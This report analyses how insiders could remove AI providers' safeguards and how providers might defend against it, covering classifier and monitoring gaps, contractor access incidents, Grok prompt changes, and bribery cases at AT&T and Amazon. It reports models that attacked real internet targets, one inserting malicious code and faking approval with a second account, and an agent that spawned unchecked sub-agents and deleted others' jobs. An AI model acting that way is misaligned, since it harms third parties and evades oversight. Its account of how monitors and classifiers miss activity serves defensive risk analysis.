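# Insider-enabled removal of AI safeguards and how providers could defend against it

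## What does it mean for an insider to remove an AI model's safeguards?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop AI models and sell access to them through their own apps and through programming interfaces that other businesses build on. People could misuse these models to help make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Providers therefore use safeguards, which are measures that stop or detect harmful use. These range from training a model to refuse harmful requests to checking who the customer is.

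Much of the work on how safeguards fail concerns outsiders who trick a model into answering. Insiders are the employees, contractors and vendor staff who have authorized access to a provider's systems or models. They have less need to trick the model, because some of them can switch a safeguard off or give a customer a version of the model that never had it. Partners are outside organizations with special access, such as cloud resellers, data vendors and evaluators, and they sometimes have similar powers. Providers acknowledge the problem in principle. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quotes OpenAI's position that safeguards must withstand malicious actors "either internal or external".

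### The layers and who can change them

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the provider rewards the model for declining harmful requests. This behavior is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and further training can undo it. Providers also sell further training as fine-tuning, which uses the customer's own data. Anthropic filters that data and tests the resulting model, but it disclosed in its February 2026 risk report that it turns these checks off in a very limited number of low-risk cases, which it negotiates individually.

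The system prompt consists of instructions that the serving software places before the user's conversation. Staff can edit it without retraining the model. Anthropic also adds instructions automatically when it detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025).

A blocking classifier is a separate model that reads requests and answers and stops prohibited ones. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes such classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company added them because refusal training is weak by itself, since many widely known tricks get past most models' refusals. Because the classifier is separate, an insider can remove it without changing the model. The model's trained refusals would remain, but outsiders already know how to get past them.

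The provider stores exchanges for a time so that software and people can search them for misuse that blocking missed. Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, saying that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts so that no single exchange reveals it.

Finally, Anthropic vets customers before letting them work without the classifiers. Its staff look at whether the organization is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protects its own systems.

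| Layer | Where it lives | Who could change it | Whom a change reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model's weights | Training and fine-tuning teams; staff who decide which version of a model a customer gets | Everyone who uses that version |
| System prompt | Text in the serving software | Product and safeguards staff; business customers, for their own applications | One product, one customer or one conversation |
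| Blocking classifiers | Separate models on the serving path, including on cloud partners' platforms | Engineers who run the serving system; staff who grant exemptions | All customers, one organization or one named user |
| Logging and review | The provider's storage, or the customer's own cloud account | Engineers who run the data systems; reviewers who close alerts; the customer's staff, where the customer holds the logs | Anything from one account to all traffic |
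| Customer vetting | Decisions and records of the people who vet | Staff who approve applicants; vendors who screen their own contractors | One customer, or everyone a vendor supplies |

Anthropic names the teams that shape its layers but not the people who have permission to change those layers, so the staff column is partly inferred from each team's work. Other providers may divide the work differently.

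Removing safeguards for fewer customers is generally harder to detect. If an insider switched the classifiers off for all customers, the provider's routine tests would have a fair chance of showing it within days. An exemption, meaning an approved reduction of safeguards for a named customer, partner or team, changes nothing for anybody else, and one improper entry among many legitimate ones is much harder to see. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organizations to individuals instead of the whole organization, which limits how much any one exemption exposes but creates more entries to check.

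The logging layer is also changing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out an opt-in scheme that lets business customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated monitoring still checks for misuse, but the alerts go to the customer, whose own staff review them. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this, but under this scheme the person who decides whether an alert matters may work for the organization whose activity triggered it.

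### Why somebody can always remove them

In practice, a provider cannot eliminate the problem by making its safeguards impossible to remove, because it needs versions of its models without safeguards.

The most obvious reason is testing. To learn how dangerous a model is, the provider has to see what it can do when it does not refuse. Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, and the other had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. With the safeguards on, the trial would mostly have measured refusals. Graders from Deloitte gave the assisted group an average of 63 percent and the control group 25 percent, but every plan contained critical failures.

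Providers keep helpful-only models for this kind of work, which are versions trained to comply without refusing. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic had helpful-only snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview alongside the standard version during training, and used them in a virology trial and in tests of influence operations. Researchers also need helpful-only models for comparison. To judge whether a jailbreak has defeated the classifiers, Anthropic compares the answer the jailbreak produces with a helpful-only model's answer to the same question.

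Defensive security work gives providers a commercial reason to offer a model with fewer safeguards. A model that can find flaws in software is useful to the people who must repair them, and a classifier that blocks attackers will also block many defenders. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. When a request to Fable 5 touched on cybersecurity, chemistry or biology, the safeguards passed it to an older and less capable model. According to *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026), Mythos 5 had far fewer safeguards and went only to a select group of cyber defenders. The difference between the public product and the restricted one was therefore a matter of configuration and access. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

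Life-sciences companies and governments also do some work that the classifiers would block, and some of them hold exemptions. Outside evaluators need reduced safeguards for the same reason internal testers do. One such evaluator ran unreleased Anthropic models without safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic now sets requirements partners must meet before doing this.

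At any moment, a number of people inside and around a provider are authorized to access a model with reduced safeguards, or to give others that access. A defender's task is to ensure that they use and grant this access only for approved purposes.

### Four ways a safeguard comes off

A bribed or self-dealing insider removes a safeguard for gain. A customer might pay an engineer to add its account to the exempt list, or a contractor might resell access to a helpful-only model. A bribe could also be a promised job or a stake in the customer's business.

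An insider may also share access without payment, perhaps out of friendship, resentment, political conviction, or impatience with an approval process that seems slow and pointless. The harm can be the same, but defenses that make bribes more expensive or trace money do little to stop an insider who isn't being paid.

Someone can also create a gap in safeguards by accident, by setting a configuration wrongly or using a setting outside its intended scope, without anyone noticing. Anthropic has disclosed a gap of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a flag meant for internal use disabled both blocking and logging for vendors' contractors. Because a single setting controlled both, the error that let harmful traffic through also suppressed the record of it.

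Finally, management can approve a removal. Many approvals are sound, such as an exemption for a vaccine laboratory that the provider has carefully vetted. Others amount to management override, in which senior people use their authority to bypass a control, perhaps to keep a large customer. Both kinds of removal have real approval, so checking only for approval will not distinguish them.

On the serving system, the four can look identical because each can leave the same setting with the same value. To tell them apart, an auditor has to find out who knew of the change, who gained from it and who agreed to it. A bribed employee can disguise a deliberate change by filing the paperwork for an ordinary exemption or by letting it pass for a mistake, so an auditor should be slow to call a gap in the safeguards an accident merely because nobody has found a motive.

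### Jailbreaks and stolen weights

A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests so that a model answers what it should refuse. The jailbreaker is an ordinary user, and the safeguards stay on throughout. Getting past good classifiers takes a long time. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early version of its classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four of those did so on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more. The answers also tended to lose detail. On one question, the successful jailbreaks averaged 6.0 points for content, against 9.6 for a helpful-only model, probably in part because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

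Someone who gets access through an insider skips that work and gets the model's full answers. Similarly, if Anthropic's output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful requests as a result, the company would consider that period worse than one in which a universal jailbreak, a trick that works across a whole subject, was available.

Removing a safeguard as an insider differs from stealing model weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other machines and train it to stop refusing requests. The provider can no longer log the use, cut off access or restore a safeguard. When an insider removes a safeguard, the model stays on machines that the provider or its partner controls, and the provider can reverse the change as soon as somebody finds it. The harm therefore depends heavily on how long the removal lasts.

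Anthropic separates these routes in its analysis of biological and chemical weapons. Its February 2026 list has eight variants, including jailbreaks that an attacker finds or buys, theft of the weights, and abuse of an exemption, either by an attacker who wins approval as a trusted customer or by one who steals such a customer's access key. None of the published variants involves an employee switching off the classifiers, but the company redacted one of the eight. Exemption abuse is the closest to insider removal, and it becomes an insider case if someone who vets customers knows an application is false rather than being deceived by it.

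Providers' public promises about insiders mostly concern theft. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the security standard for its more capable models at the time. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the policy's definition of a sophisticated insider as someone who has permanent access, or can request time-limited access, to the machines that handle the weights. This definition is sensible for theft but fits safeguard removal poorly, because an employee who approves exemptions may have no access to those machines and can still grant a customer the exemption it wants.

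### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues ask whether an insider has the means to cause the harm, including the ability to do it covertly, whether the insider is inclined to, and whether access controls and monitoring would leave an opportunity to do it undetected. Harm requires means, inclination and opportunity, so a provider that could reliably remove any one of them would be safe from that insider.

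Their guide mainly considers an insider who misuses the model personally. To assess means, they propose that providers report how much the internal model adds to what an expert could already do. But if an insider sells access, the buyer supplies the expertise and the plan, and the insider only needs to know which setting to change or which approval to give. Providers therefore can't count on insiders lacking the means, because the people who maintain a safeguard have to know how to change it.

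Motive is harder to observe. Providers can run background checks, record security violations and give staff a confidential way to report an approach from outside. Delaney and colleagues recommend all of these but conclude that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk. Much of the defense therefore depends on limiting opportunity. For this, they ask for information an auditor can check: how many people hold each level of access, how many can use models with reduced safeguards, and whether the provider logs every interaction. They would send this information to regulators in a confidential annex, since a detailed account of the defenses would also help a malicious insider.

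Three terms describe how a provider limits an insider's opportunity, and each has a counterpart in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on basic security practices, which draws on the published practices of the Forum's member companies. Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. Two-person approval means a change takes effect only after a second authorized person agrees. Standing access is permission a person holds all the time, not just for an approved task, and the Forum advises firms to avoid the persistent credentials that often come with it. An insider with standing access can act on the day an offer arrives, without first having to give someone a reason for requesting access.

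## Has it happened at an AI provider?

No one has publicly proven a case of someone paying an insider at an AI provider to remove a safeguard. But safeguards have lapsed in other ways, sometimes for weeks or months. Most of the detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, which has published more about its own failures than its competitors have, so the number of Anthropic cases doesn't show that its controls are worse.

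### The human-feedback gap

AI providers pay people to talk with their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. Anthropic gets much of this work through outside vendors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms used for this work. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026.

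The cause was the internal-use flag described earlier, which requests from the feedback platforms also carried. The flag switched off the classifiers' logging as well as their blocking, so their records would have shown no alerts from the vendors' contractors whether or not any contractor had asked for something dangerous. Anthropic could investigate later only because the system kept transcripts of the conversations.

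According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model, not just rate a fixed set of answers. The vendors, not Anthropic, screened these people. Anthropic has since written that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", its term for the less well-resourced attackers in its analysis of biological and chemical weapons. It adds in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got hired at a vendor, for instance to do red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. For eleven months, then, a contract job would have been enough to get access to Anthropic's models without the biological classifiers, with no need to bribe anyone.

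This looks like an accident rather than one of the other three ways a safeguard can come off. The gap existed from the first day of the classifiers and covered every vendor, whereas a bribed insider would normally want an inconspicuous change that helped one customer. The public evidence doesn't rule out that someone noticed the gap and quietly used it.

Anthropic looked for signs of that by having one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every human turn from the period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served either harmless or harmful ends, and no clearly concerning misuse.

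The review is decent evidence against widespread or careless misuse. If hundreds of contractors had openly asked for help with weapons, a capable model reading all their messages should have caught many of them. The review is much weaker evidence against misuse by a few careful people.

The red-teaming transcripts are the hardest to clear. A red-teamer's job is to write what an attacker would write, so a genuine attempt may look the same as a test, and Anthropic thinks an attacker could have obtained this role. Suppose the 30 transcripts came from the 378 flagged ones, and ten of the 378 were genuine attempts. A random sample of 30 would miss all ten about 43 percent of the time. About 35 of the 378 would have to be genuine for the sample to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and the staff member reading it would still have to recognize it.

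A review that starts from individual flagged transcripts could also miss a patient attacker who spread the work over many conversations.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. It argues in part that the conversations were mostly short, while serious help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that sustained use is more dangerous but doubts that short use is safe. Somebody who already has most of what a weapon requires may be stuck on one problem, and a single good answer could solve it. The disagreement is about how weapons projects fail, which can't be determined from the transcripts. Short conversations are fairly reassuring if most would-be attackers lack many skills at once, but less so if some lack only one.

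The gap also led Anthropic to correct a risk rating from very low to low. Its February 2026 report had given the very low rating to the risk from non-novel biological and chemical weapons while the gap was still open. The company now says that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". This omission is in some ways more worrying than the flag, because a team can check every system on its list and still miss one that was never listed.

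Anthropic drew a similar conclusion, writing that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The rest of its report supports this. Filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of the training data had been misconfigured for several model generations. thezvi describes another case, in which models under evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites three times. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, begun after events at OpenAI. thezvi writes that if someone claimed to have got around Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance that the requests had never passed through them.

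### Unauthorized access to Mythos Preview

The second case involved people who knew they were exceeding their permission. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. The group gathered information about unreleased AI models in a private Discord channel. According to The Next Web, someone then working for an Anthropic contractor appears to have been involved, and the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

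Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had reached beyond that environment or affected its core systems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access, but had not used it for cyberattacks. It is unclear how far anyone outside the group had checked the claim about cyberattacks when the articles appeared.

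Anthropic's August report describes a very similar incident. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The month, model and vendor setting match, so the two accounts probably concern the same event, but this is an inference. Anthropic's April statement mentioned no key, and the summaries of its August report mention no Discord group.

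The access path stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable through it for roughly two of them. Anthropic learned of the incident from a tip, contained it within 90 minutes, and closed the path the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. The response was fast, but it depended on someone writing in, and the main opportunity for harm was in the two weeks or more before they did.

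This case also overlapped with the first one. Mythos Preview was accidentally running without its blocking biological classifiers on the path that the contractors used. This made a deliberate breach of an access rule more serious, because the people responsible also got a model with fewer safeguards without having to switch anything off.

Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. thezvi agrees about biological weapons but worries more about distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model on them. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it yields roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the other model measurably better at high-risk tasks. Logs are fairly good at revealing distillation because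 copying on that scale would show up as high volume even if each conversation looked innocent. Cyber misuse is harder to judge from logs because a request to find a software flaw reads much the same whether the person plans to repair it or exploit it.

The incident best fits an insider who takes or shares access without payment. No account mentions money, and the group's interest in unreleased models suggests curiosity and status as motives. But a paid insider could have used the same position. The contractor's employee had a legitimate reason to be in the vendor's environment and knew people outside who wanted what was there, and a buyer would look for both in someone to bribe.

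### The changes to Grok's system prompt

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, had two incidents in 2025 in which an employee changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, without approval. Neither change removed a protection against misuse. They matter here because the system prompt is one of the layers that hold safeguards, and whoever can add a sentence to it can usually delete one too.

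In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said on X that an employee had made the change believing it would help, without asking anyone else at the company to confirm it. He said that the change did not fit xAI's values and that the company had reversed it once users pointed it out.

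On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users on X asked it about unrelated topics. xAI said publicly that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated xAI's internal policies. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but said that whoever made this one had circumvented it.

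xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could see and comment on every change. It also promised further checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Publishing Grok's instructions would help most against changes like the one that had just happened, which affected everybody who used Grok on X. It would help less against a corrupt removal of safeguards, because an instruction that applied to a single customer need not appear in the published text, and readers can't tell whether the running system uses that text. The promise of stricter review is more relevant to corrupt removals, although xAI effectively admitted in its May statement that its existing review depended on employees choosing to go through it.

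On Babuschkin's account, an insider made the February change without being paid to, and either thought the approval process unnecessary or did not think about it. The May change is harder to classify. xAI called it unauthorized, which would rule out an accident or a management decision, but did not publicly name the person or give a motive. Political conviction is the obvious guess, given the subject. For both changes, outsiders have only the company's statements as evidence.

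### An approved test and an unmonitored agent

Two further incidents show that serious problems can occur even when nobody inside a provider is corrupt. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating Claude Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately enabled. The reduced safeguards were part of the arrangement, so this counts as a removal approved by management. Between July 25 and 28 the institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models. In ten of the runs, a model acted on its own against real targets on the internet. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which was running with its cyber classifiers disabled. In the most serious one, according to rud.is, the model tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and used a second account to fake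 approval for it. The institute later said no harm resulted.

The approval was probably reasonable, and the trouble came from combining weaker safeguards with an open internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 31, describes the response. Besides setting requirements for outside testers, the company is building controls to keep its employees from accidentally running agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) with weaker protections than intended.

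The second incident happened inside Anthropic. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged this employee's AI use nor covered it with automated monitoring. Following old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started more agents with their permission checks switched off, and the monitoring did not cover those either. Anthropic found out what was happening because one of them deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs.

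Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but concedes that it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. An accident is still the most likely explanation, though if the employee had deliberately arranged the incident for money, the available evidence might have looked almost the same. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks.

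### No proven bribe so far

| Case | What was missing | How it came to light | Best classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback gap, May 2025 to April 2026 | Biological classifiers and the record of their flags | Anthropic discovered it after about eleven months | Accident |
| Access to Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Limits on who could use the model; biological classifiers were already off | A tip from outside | Insider acting without known payment |
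| Grok prompt change, February 2025 | Approval for a change to the system prompt | Users read the prompt | Insider acting without known payment |
| Grok prompt change, May 2025 | Review of a change to the system prompt | Users saw strange answers | Insider, motive undisclosed |
| UK AI Security Institute test, July 2026 | Normal safeguards, by agreement | The institute reported what the models had done | Approved removal |
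| Unmonitored agents at Anthropic | Logging, monitoring and permission checks | An agent deleted other people's jobs | Probably an accident |

None of these cases involves a proven payment. As of early December 2026, no prosecution or publicly announced dismissal for selling access to a model with reduced safeguards appears to have followed. Microsoft's lawsuit over Storm-2139, a group that resold access to AI services, concerned stolen customer credentials, not bribed staff.

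This should reassure defenders only to the extent that a bribed removal would have become public. Most of the known cases surfaced because something visibly went wrong or an outsider spoke up. Grok's answers were visible to millions of people, and the deleted jobs belonged to colleagues who would notice they were gone. A corrupt exemption has no such visible effect, and neither the customer nor the insider has any reason to report it.

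If corrupt removals happen *n* times and each has a probability *q* of becoming public, the chance of seeing no public case is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Here *q* is the probability that the provider detects a removal multiplied by the probability that somebody then discloses it. Nobody has measured either probability. If, for illustration, providers detect one in four removals and one in five of those becomes public, *q* is 5 percent, and the chance that none of ten corrupt removals would become public is about 60 percent. It would take about 45 removals for the chance of seeing no public case to fall below 10 percent.

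When logging is off, the first factor in *q* falls toward zero. A provider that searched its classifier flags for the human-feedback gap would have found nothing, whatever the contractors had done. Partial monitoring is better, but it can cover few requests. According to rud.is, when Anthropic wrote its August report, one of its two internal monitors read only 0.2 percent of requests that used tools but came from outside the common coding setups. If requests are picked independently, this monitor had about an 18 percent chance of reading at least one of 100 such requests from an insider. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

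The monitors' main purpose, as thezvi describes it, is also different: they look for a model that deceives its user, goes against the user's intentions, sabotages its task or tries to escape observation. When the user is a corrupt employee, a model that does what the employee wants may give the monitors little to flag, although they also look for attempts to weaken Anthropic's own security. Evidence of a bribe would more likely be in the record of who changed a setting, or in payment records and private messages that a provider does not have.

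Anthropic's report also argues from an absence of cases, but about an attack for which the argument is stronger. In this attack, someone hijacks an agent that is exempt from the classifiers by planting instructions in the material it reads. Anthropic reasons that if this worked reliably, criminals would already be doing it on a large scale to get ordinary computing work done for free, and no significant operation of that kind seems to have succeeded. Theft on that scale would show up on someone's bill, so the absence of known cases is some evidence that the attack does not work reliably. The absence of known bribery cases is weaker evidence that bribery has not happened, because a single bribed exemption would not show up on any bill.

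The second factor, disclosure, depends on companies that have little to gain from it. A provider that caught an employee selling access could quietly dismiss them. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguard failures. Even that account is incomplete, because Anthropic redacted some incidents, and the trust that can demand an outside review of the report had not asked for one. But Anthropic voluntarily published several embarrassing failures, which makes it somewhat less likely that it knew of a bribery case and left it out.

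There is also some evidence that demand for sold access has been limited, at least for biological weapons. For eleven months, about 50,000 weakly screened people could use models without the biological classifiers, and a search of what they wrote found no clear attempt at misuse. If many attackers had been looking for a way in through insiders, a few of them should have found this one, since it took so little effort. But attackers may not have known about the gap, and the inference does not extend to cyberattacks, which have more potential buyers, with more money.

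## What do bribery cases at other companies show?

No public case proves a bribe at an AI provider, so the closest evidence comes from companies whose staff could lift a restriction that customers would pay to escape. US prosecutors have documented two such schemes in detail, one at the phone company AT&T and one on Amazon's marketplace. Cases at Meta, Coinbase and the exploit developer Trenchant are less well documented publicly, but they involve other kinds of insiders and buyers.

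### The AT&T unlocking scheme

AT&T sold phones at a subsidized price or in installments, and used software to lock each phone to its network. The company removed the lock once the customer met the contract's terms. A customer who got a phone unlocked earlier could move to a cheaper carrier and stop paying AT&T. Staff at AT&T's call center in Bothell, Washington, could submit unlock requests for customers who qualified.

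In mid-2012 Muhammad Fahd, a citizen of Pakistan and Grenada, contacted one of these employees on Facebook under a false name. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*, he offered the employee significant sums to unlock phones secretly and asked the employee to recruit colleagues. Fahd collected lists of phone identification numbers from businesses that sold unlocking to the public, and the employees submitted them as if the customers were eligible. Websites using the name of one such business charged $10 to $50 a phone, GeekWire reported. At this stage the employees used their own logins and an unlocking tool that AT&T had given them, so no hacking was needed.

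In spring 2013 AT&T introduced a new unlocking system that made this harder, and Fahd hired a software developer to get around it. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Second Superseding Indictment* (2018), two employees then installed malware that gathered information about AT&T's systems, and each received $11,000 by wire in April. The indictment also describes a second program, which the group built next to submit unlock requests automatically from outside the company. It used valid employee logins, apparently including those of some people who had no part in the scheme.

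Automation increased the number of unlock requests, which exposed the scheme. CDRinfo's *AT&T Says Employees Secretely Injected Code To Unlock Smartphones* (2015) reports that a surge in requests alerted AT&T in September 2013. By October the company had found the malware and identified several of the employees running it. In a later lawsuit covered by eWeek, AT&T alleged that thousands of fraudulent requests had gone through under a single employee's identification number. The employees left after AT&T's investigators approached them.

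Fahd began recruiting new insiders in November 2014. That month, a person who had installed the 2013 malware handed another employee a specially configured router to connect inside AT&T's offices. Such devices let the group into the internal network. AT&T had caught the first insiders after a little over a year, but their replacements worked for almost three years, until the conspiracy ended in about September 2017, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office.

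Prosecutors said the bribes totaled more than $1 million. One insider received $428,500, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019). Some payments were much smaller, including two Western Union transfers of $4,052 and $948 in November 2014. Fahd told the employees to set up shell companies and write invoices so the deposits would look like business income.

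AT&T's forensic analysis counted 1,900,033 unlocked phones, slightly fewer than the two million in the indictment, and a loss of $201.5 million. Associated Press' *Bothell workers helped Pakistani in $200 million phone fraud* reports that the loss figure covers only unpaid phones, not lost service contracts. It also reports that three workers received a total of $922,000 and that Fahd made at least $5.3 million. Together, the three workers received about 49 cents per phone, while AT&T lost about $106.

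In 2021 a judge sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison and ordered him to repay just over $200 million. His main contact at AT&T got 18 months, and two other workers got probation. The Justice Department says the scheme lasted seven years, but the dates in the indictment span about five and a half.

A similar fraud at T-Mobile worked without bribes. Fortune (2022) describes how Argishti Khudaverdyan, a former T-Mobile store owner, made roughly $25 million between 2014 and 2019 by unlocking phones with employees' credentials. He got the credentials by sending phishing emails and tricking the help desk into resetting passwords. A buyer who can't corrupt an insider may be able to impersonate one, and the buyer's actions would then be logged under an innocent employee's account.

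### Reinstating suspended sellers on Amazon

Amazon suspends outside sellers for offenses such as selling unsafe or counterfeit goods and manipulating reviews. A suspended seller can appeal, usually by explaining what went wrong and how they will fix it. Some Amazon employees and contractors can review these appeals and reinstate accounts. They can also read the annotations, an internal log of why Amazon acted against each seller.

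The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Indictment* (2020) charged six people who had worked as consultants to Amazon sellers with paying insiders, from at least July 2017, for reinstatements, confidential data and attacks on competitors. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020) puts the number of insiders at ten or more. The reinstated products included dietary supplements that had drawn safety complaints and electronics that Amazon had flagged as flammable.

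Insiders restored some listings by hand. In other cases, they approved appeals they had helped write. An auditor reviewing one of these appeals would have found a stated reason and a decision by an authorized person. The auditor could have detected the problem only by knowing about the payment or reassessing the appeal.

EcommerceBytes' *More Details about Consultant's Role in Amazon Bribery Scheme* quotes a sentencing memorandum in which prosecutors describe a $6,000 bribe for one reinstatement. Information cost less, with Ephraim Rosenberg, one of the consultants, making 33 payments to an employee in Seattle during 2018 that totaled $18,650, an average of about $565. Associated Press' *Amazon investigating claims of bribes and leaked data* cites a Wall Street Journal report from that year that put bribes for sales data or the deletion of bad reviews at $80 to $2,000.

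Prosecutors cited over $100,000 in bribes and a competitive advantage worth more than $100 million. The true total for bribes is probably much higher. The US tax authority, which helped investigate, reported that Rohit Kadimisetty, another of the six, admitted responsibility for $100,000 by himself (IRS, 2022), and Rosenberg's payments in Seattle seem to have been separate. The $100 million figure is the sales revenue of sellers and products after their reinstatement, not the conspirators' profit or Amazon's loss. Amazon may even have earned money from these sales, because it charges sellers fees.

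Former employees did much of the recruiting. Kadimisetty worked in seller support in Hyderabad, India, until 2015. He later moved to California, where he passed on sellers' requests to contacts in India and negotiated the contacts' bribes. Nishad Kunju also worked in seller support, and took bribes until Amazon fired him in August 2018. He then recruited and paid his former colleagues. The group also used stolen staff information to find employees whose access would be worth buying.

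Meyer (2018) reported in *Amazon Is Fighting a Bribery Problem* that Amazon's management had received a tip about bribery in May 2018. Kadimisetty left the scheme late that year, after Amazon fired several of his contacts, but others continued. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison* describes how Hadis Nuhanovic responded to a dismissal by bribing more employees. The conspiracy lasted until September 2020, the month of the indictment.

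Nuhanovic was sentenced to 20 months in prison, Joseph Nilsen to 18 months and Kadimisetty to 10 months. Judge Richard Jones told Nilsen, "The only reason you stopped is because you were caught." Rosenberg and Kristen Leccese got probation with home confinement. Kunju was still a fugitive when the IRS published *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023).

Rosenberg's lawyers argued that Amazon had helped create the demand. Its automated notices often left sellers unsure what they had done wrong, and employees began selling the annotations that explained it. EcommerceBytes quotes the defense as saying that such services advertised on Google. The lawyers were asking for leniency, so they had reason to present the buyers kindly. Still, some sellers plausibly had good grounds for reinstatement and paid because the official route seemed hopeless.

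### Meta, Coinbase and Trenchant

The Meta case also involved customers who could not get help. In November 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over the previous year for improperly taking over users' accounts, sometimes for bribes. TheWrap's *Meta Fired More Than 2 Dozen Workers for Taking Over Customer Accounts* notes that some were contract security guards whom Meta had given access to "Oops", an internal tool for restoring locked accounts. PetaPixel's *Meta Workers 'Hijacked' Instagram Accounts and Demanded Bribes* (2022) adds that outside firms charged locked-out users for access to insiders.

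*Meta reportedly fired employees for hijacking user accounts* (Panorama.am, 2022) reports that hackers paid some workers thousands of dollars and that an internal investigation led to the dismissals. According to Fox Business' *Meta fires several employees, security guards for 'hijacking user accounts'*, Meta told staff to stop using the tool after its use had grown and several people had abused it. These accounts rely on a newspaper's reading of internal documents and on unnamed sources, so they are weaker evidence than the guilty pleas in the AT&T and Amazon cases.

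At Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, criminals offered support agents outside the US cash for customers' names, addresses, account data and images of identity documents, according to Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025). The criminals used this information to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their money. The theft affected more than 69,000 customers, and some of the agents worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing company, according to Fortune (2025).

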